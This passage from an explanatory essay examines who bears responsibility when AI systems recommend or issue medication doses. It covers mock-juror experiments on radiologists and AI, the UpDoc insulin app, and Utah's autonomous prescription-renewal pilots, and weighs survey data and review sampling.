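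Two signatures can also make it harder to tell what went wrong. The physician may say she relied on the pharmacist to check the dose, and the pharmacist may say he relied on the physician to know the patient. Holm and colleagues point out that causation is already hard to establish when people in different organisations have all made errors. A record of what each person checked, such as who confirmed the patient's weight, would be more useful than two names, especially because staff often sign for double checks that were neither independent nor complete.

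### What mock jurors thought of a missed bleed

In a 2026 experiment reported in *The radiologist-AI workflow and the risk of medical malpractice claims* in Nature Health, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues tested how the order of work affects blame by giving 282 mock jurors an invented malpractice case. In the case, described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, a radiologist missed a bleed on a scan that an AI system had correctly flagged as abnormal, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage.

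Each juror read one of two versions, assigned at random. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it before and after seeing the AI's result. The radiologist found no bleed in either version. Nearly 75% of jurors thought the radiologist who read the scan once had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53% for the one who read it twice.

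The difference is 22 percentage points. If the two groups were about the same size, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 11 to 33 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But most jurors still blamed the radiologist who had read the scan twice. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that jurors may see two readings as careful professional judgement and a single reading as passive deference to the machine, though the experiment didn't examine their reasons. The explanation for the single reading is puzzling, because the radiologist who read the scan once had disagreed with the machine.

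A hospital might take this as a legal argument for having physicians enter a dose before they see the AI's. The record could show that the physician thought for herself, but it could also be used against her. If she entered 40 units, saw that the AI recommended 50 and signed for 50, the patient's lawyer could point out that her original dose was correct.

In the experiment, the radiologist rejected correct AI advice, whereas a physician who signs for a harmful AI dose has accepted wrong advice. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether reading twice would reduce liability when the AI misses the abnormality. The jurors also judged a missed diagnosis, which is easier to call wrong than a dose.

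### How fear of blame could favour the AI's dose

Penn State reports that in earlier work by the same researchers, using the same case, jurors were less likely to hold the radiologist liable if the radiologist had agreed with the AI than if the radiologist had disagreed with it. Telling jurors how often the AI made errors also reduced blame. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI because "if you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you". He expects patients to undergo unnecessary tests and follow-up as a result.

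The same incentive could affect doses. Suppose a physician thinks that the AI's dose of 50 units has a 2% chance of harming her patient and her own choice of 40 has a 1% chance. If the patient is harmed, she expects a 30% chance of being blamed for accepting the AI's dose and a 70% chance of being blamed for overruling it. Her overall risk of blame is then 0.6% if she signs for 50 and 0.7% if she signs for 40, even though 50 doubles the risk to her patient. These figures are invented, and no published experiment seems to have measured whether fear of liability changes the doses physicians sign for.

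Clinicians may hold a colleague less responsible for agreeing with an AI when the AI was confident. LaRocco and colleagues asked 136 American prescribers to rate, from 0 to 5, how responsible various parties were when a patient had a serious reaction to a drug that an AI agent had prescribed. In two scenarios, the AI had referred the case to a clinician, who agreed with it. Respondents rated the clinician's responsibility an average of 0.16 points lower when the AI had been highly confident than when it had not. The difference is small and comes from an exploratory analysis, but it suggests that clinicians could feel safer approving a wrong dose when the AI is highly confident in it.

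A hospital could reduce this pressure by telling staff that it will support reasonable, documented overrides, and by reviewing harmful doses as thoroughly when staff followed the software as when they overrode it.

### One approval for many insulin doses

Some systems don't require a signature on each dose. UpDoc is a prescription app that tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take. Its FDA clearance was publicly posted on 23 December 2025, according to HLTH's *UpDoc Debuts First FDA-Cleared Patient-Facing Clinical LLM for Insulin Management* (2026). The patient reports glucose readings, meals and symptoms by voice or text, or the app collects readings from a glucose monitor.

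The clinician approves a treatment plan in advance. According to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, she chooses the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose targets and the rule for changing the dose. She also sets instructions for non-emergency high or low blood sugar. The software then calculates each dose from her settings. The app uses a language model to talk to patients, but the dosing logic is deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same dose.

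For example, a physician might approve a plan that starts a patient on 10 units a day, adds 2 units every three days while the morning glucose is too high, and sets a maximum of 40. The software could then raise the dose 15 times over 45 days, to 40 units, without further approval from her. She has in effect approved all 16 doses.

A mistake in the plan could therefore affect many doses. Suppose she sets the maximum at half a unit per kilogram for the man with the false weight. The limit would be 50 units instead of 40, and the software could gradually raise his dose above the maximum she intended. His glucose readings might stop the increases before then, if he reports them correctly.

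The clearance doesn't establish that patients do better with UpDoc. The FDA found it substantially equivalent to an earlier insulin product, d-Nav, and the summary lists clinical studies as "not applicable". The company submitted usability tests and software documentation instead. The FDA also approved a plan that lets the company later change the default glucose target, raise or lower the largest dose clinicians can set, and add calculations for meals. The company must tell users about changes and keep the dosing logic deterministic. Clinicians who approved a treatment plan under the old version will need to read those notices.

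### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah's pilot goes further in that no clinician sets a plan for the software to follow. Software from Doctronic, a health technology company, renews existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* bars it from starting a drug, changing a treatment plan or handling controlled substances. The software covers about 190 medicines but no injectable drugs, so it doesn't renew insulin.

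Physicians review fewer renewals as the pilot progresses. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), a physician reviews the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before the prescription goes out, and the next 1,000 afterwards. After that, the software refers a case to a clinician only when its own rules require it. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's summary, adds that physicians will check a random sample of about 10%. The original prescriber approved the drug and dose, but perhaps months earlier and without knowing that software would renew the prescription.

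Utah waived its legal requirements for the pilot, and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The state's medical licensing board asked for the pilot to be suspended, but KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?* reports that the state declined.

Early results are mixed. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* covers the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information for the rest. They considered 31% of the referrals unnecessary. At those rates, 1,000 requests would produce about 65 renewals that physicians wouldn't yet have approved and 87 referrals they would consider unnecessary.

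The 91% may overstate how good the recommendations were, since the physicians were judging information that the AI had gathered and were primed by the recommendation it had already made. Nonalgorithmic, citing data that journalists obtained, also reports that the software completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests by itself between January and September.

#### Who answers for a renewal

Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds its AI to the same standard as a physician, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. Yet its terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for prescription renewals in its *Policy Memorandum* of 6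 May 2026, reasoning that Doctronic was in practice exercising clinical judgement.

In a newer Utah pilot, Nolla Health's software chooses among eight acne creams and gels. After the first 100 patients, it sends prescriptions without prior review. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that each prescription still carries a clinician's name, although no person writes it. If a patient were harmed, a court would have to decide what responsibility that clinician had accepted.

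### The case for and against acting without a signature

The best argument for Utah's approach is that ordinary renewals often get little scrutiny. The state's memorandum describes covering clinicians who work through a queue of requests and barely look at recent test results. It also cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. If software renews a blood pressure drug for someone who would otherwise run out, it may prevent more harm than it causes. Utah doesn't yet have robust evidence of such benefits. By the spring, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, but physicians were still authorising every prescription.

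The main risk is that a dose can become wrong while the prescription stays the same, for instance if the patient's kidneys deteriorate. The memorandum concedes that a full medical record matters most in long-term illness, but it recommends only that Doctronic encourage patients to share theirs. It justifies this partly by noting that the pilot excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But it also proposes requiring current laboratory results for two blood thinners, an antiplatelet drug and a diuretic that were on the pilot's list, which weakens that defence.

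The planned reviews could also miss uncommon errors. If one renewal in 200 were unsafe, the first 250 in a group would have a 29% chance of containing no unsafe ones. Later, a 10% sample of 1,000 renewals with five unsafe ones would have only a 41% chance of including any of the five, and by then the patient would already have the drug.

LaRocco and colleagues argue that autonomous prescribing is acceptable only under three conditions. The software must stop and refer the case to a clinician when its confidence is low, and that confidence must be calibrated. It must also distinguish cases where several treatments are reasonable from cases where it has too little information. It must record how it reached each decision, so that others can audit the decision and assign responsibility. They acknowledge that a system meeting these conditions would look more like supervised decision support than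 an autonomous prescriber.

Their survey gives some support for the first condition. About 67% of respondents said they wouldn't permit AI to prescribe without such a mechanism, though people opposed to autonomous prescribing in any form could have given that answer too. Support for AI prescribing without a clinician's approval was 5% or less for new prescriptions and for refills of high-risk drugs, but reached 23.5% for refills of low-risk drugs for patients without complex conditions. Most respondents came from a single university hospital system, and the survey didn't ask about software that adjusts doses.

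When the AI lacked enough knowledge about a case, 46.9% of respondents wanted it to show no recommendation, compared with 15.3% when several treatments were reasonable. Withholding advice can also be unsafe, since clinicians in Jabbour's study omitted more needed treatments when the AI gave no recommendation.

Respondents also held organisations, including the developer and the health system, more responsible than individuals in every scenario. The gap was narrowest when the AI showed low confidence and a clinician agreed with it anyway. LaRocco and colleagues conclude that clinicians accept more responsibility when the software shows its uncertainty. But the AI showed its confidence in the same scenarios in which the clinician reviewed the case and agreed, so the survey can't show which of the two mattered.

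A confidence threshold also wouldn't stop a dose based on a false weight if the software assigned the dose high confidence. A record of the software's inputs would show the 100 kg, but someone would probably read it only after the patient was harmed. For software that adjusts doses, a firm maximum dose and regular appointments to weigh the patient would help protect the patient even if the software didn't detect its mistake.
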